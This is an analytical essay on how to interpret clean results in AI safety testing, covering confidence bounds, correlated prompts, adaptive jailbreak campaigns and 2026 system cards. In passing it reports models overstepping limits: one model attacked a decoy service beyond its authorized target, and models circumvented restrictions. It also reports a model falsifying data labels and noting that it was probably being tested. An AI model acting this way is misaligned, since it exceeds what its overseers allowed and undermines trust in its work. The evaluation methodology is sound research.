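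For common harms, Kaur finds the reverse and describes the clean result as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". This wording could mislead, because the two results don't conflict. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, both results make the higher rate less likely. A clean result lowers its probability to 7%, and a single failure lowers it to 13%, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times.

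### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

In adaptive testing, an expert or a program reads each answer before writing the next prompt. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the analysis in their own favor by counting the prompts separately.

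Anthropic reports that the testing company 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts against Claude Fable 5.1 and could not get it to produce anything usable as a cyberweapon. If the prompts were independent trials, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.045% per prompt. If they came from 20 independent campaigns, the limit would be 14% per campaign. Anthropic does not report the number of campaigns.

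A single failed campaign can nevertheless be strong evidence of safety if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe rather than acceptable drop by a factor of nine. With fixed prompts that elicit harm from unsafe models 0.1% of the time and from acceptable ones 0.05% of the time, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to shift the odds as much.

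If the campaign also broke 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failed campaign of the first kind. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough. A developer can measure that rate only by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the result.

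### What developers have reported

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result included exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the documents described the dependence between prompts. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2, an early model, describes a test of 328 prompts with five answers to each. On four prompts, the model gave an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. With each prompt counted once, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%.

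Users receive individual answers, but the card does not give the failure rate per answer. Each of the four prompts had between one and five harmful answers, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful (0.24% to 1.2%). Anthropic noted that about half of the answers to one of these prompts were affected.

Failures tend to be concentrated in a few prompts. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 313 harmful requests 25 times each, with a basic safety instruction. It failed in 46 of 7,825 answers. These failures came from only six prompts, whereas independent failures would have been spread over about 43. Without the safety instruction, Qwen failed 485 times, on 57 prompts rather than the roughly 250 expected under independence. A beta-binomial model fitted to these counts gives a ρ of roughly 0.6 in both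 cases.

### System cards in 2026

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now contain far more tests, but results with no failures are still hard to interpret. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai responded safely to 99.98% of harmful requests about child safety, with a margin of ±0.05 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% with no margin, so the table shows no uncertainty about the perfect score. The interval for Claude Fable 5.1 also extends above 100%, a sign that the usual formula does not work for scores this close to 100%.

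These requests are in seven languages, but the table does not show how many requests there are or whether some are translations of others. A test with no failures on 100 requests, each in seven languages, would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.43% if all 700 prompts were independent, but at 3.0% if translations of the same request always had the same result.

Anthropic gives more detail for a new test of influence operations, which has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. With no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 1.9% if all 160 conversations were independent, and 17% if conversations from the same scenario always had the same outcome.

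OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 95% intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, but not for its table of harmful outcomes in simulated workplaces. Without a policy on when to ask for approval, Astra's rates of destructive actions, service disruption, weakened security and circumvented restrictions were all 0.0%. The table has no counts, so readers can't calculate an upper limit or tell whether 0.0% means no failures or a few in several thousand runs.

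The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol circumvented restrictions 0.4% of the time in the same setup. If each model had 400 independent runs, a model with Sol's failure rate would have about a 20% chance of showing no failures. The difference between 0.4% and 0.0% would then be weak evidence of improvement.

OpenAI is more careful about a test in which models faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a decoy service outside their assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary, because the test had only two decoy services. If runs against the same service always had the same outcome, the upper limit for other services of this kind would be 78%, however many runs there were. In its launch announcement,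 OpenAI says Astra went beyond its authorized target "in 0% of cases".

Another test in the card shows that a clean result on one prompt may reveal little about similar prompts. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which puts an upper limit of 0.015% on the rate for that prompt. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate 11 times that limit. The 20,000 runs gave a precise estimate only for the version of the task that explained the harm. Apollo considers the low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was probably being tested.

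### Prompts chosen because they are hard

Developers could object that upper limits don't apply to their tests, because they choose safety prompts for difficulty rather than sampling them from a population. OpenAI says it built its main safety benchmarks around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, treats its percentages as exact measurements on a fixed set of 684 safety-critical moments and omits error bars for individual models.

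The objection is correct about deployment, because a clean result on test prompts sets no upper limit on failures among real requests unless the test prompts are related to those requests in some known way. Kaur makes the same point, and found that prompts in two safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. However, most of those queries were ordinary conversations, so the comparison is weak evidence of how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

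Developers usually want readers to infer that a model that handles the hardest requests will also handle easier ones. This inference is stronger when the test includes more kinds of difficulty, because results from fifty versions of a trick that no longer works are evidence about only that trick.

The prompts may also be hard only for earlier models. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts came from attack programs instructed to defeat past GPT models. Half of the prompts came from a program that was not used to produce Astra's training data. Including them is a sensible way to check whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks, but it adds only one new source, however many prompts that program wrote.

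Even a claim about a fixed list of prompts is uncertain when the model's answers are random. In the test of Qwen2.5-7B without a safety instruction, 277 prompts had no failures in their first five answers, but 21 of those prompts had at least one failure by the 25th answer.

A sample of real tasks avoids most of these problems. OpenAI simulated Astra's behavior on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehavior (0.063%) and none at the highest level of severity. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 18,000 for the rate of highest-severity flags on such internal tasks. The limit should be higher if tasks from the same employee or project are correlated. OpenAI warns against treating the results as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

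### What a clean result supports

For the 520 prompts from 52 templates, an evaluator could write: "The model gave no harmful answers. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate for requests of this kind is 0.6% if all prompts are independent and 5.6% if prompts from the same template always give the same result." An evaluator with a believable value of ρ could add the limit for that value.

In a reporting template, Kaur asks developers to give either an estimate of ρ from the test itself or an upper bound on it. If the test finds no failures, they can give only the bound. Results from an earlier model that failed some of the prompts may suggest a value, but ρ can differ between models. Kaur also asks developers to state what counts as a trial, how many answers they collected per prompt, and whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible benchmark to detect.

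A test with no failures can be better evidence that a model has improved than that its failure rate is low. Suppose an older model failed on at least one prompt from six of the 52 templates, and the new model failed on none. If the models were equally safe, each of these six templates would be equally likely to favor either one. All six would favor the same model with probability 2/64, or about 3%, so the improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level. With only five such templates, the probability would be about 6%, which is not significant, no matter how many prompts each template had.

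By this standard, Astra's clean result in the decoy test is convincing evidence that it behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol around those two services, but weak evidence that it behaves better in general. If two models were equally safe overall, there would still be a 50% chance that one of them did better around both services.
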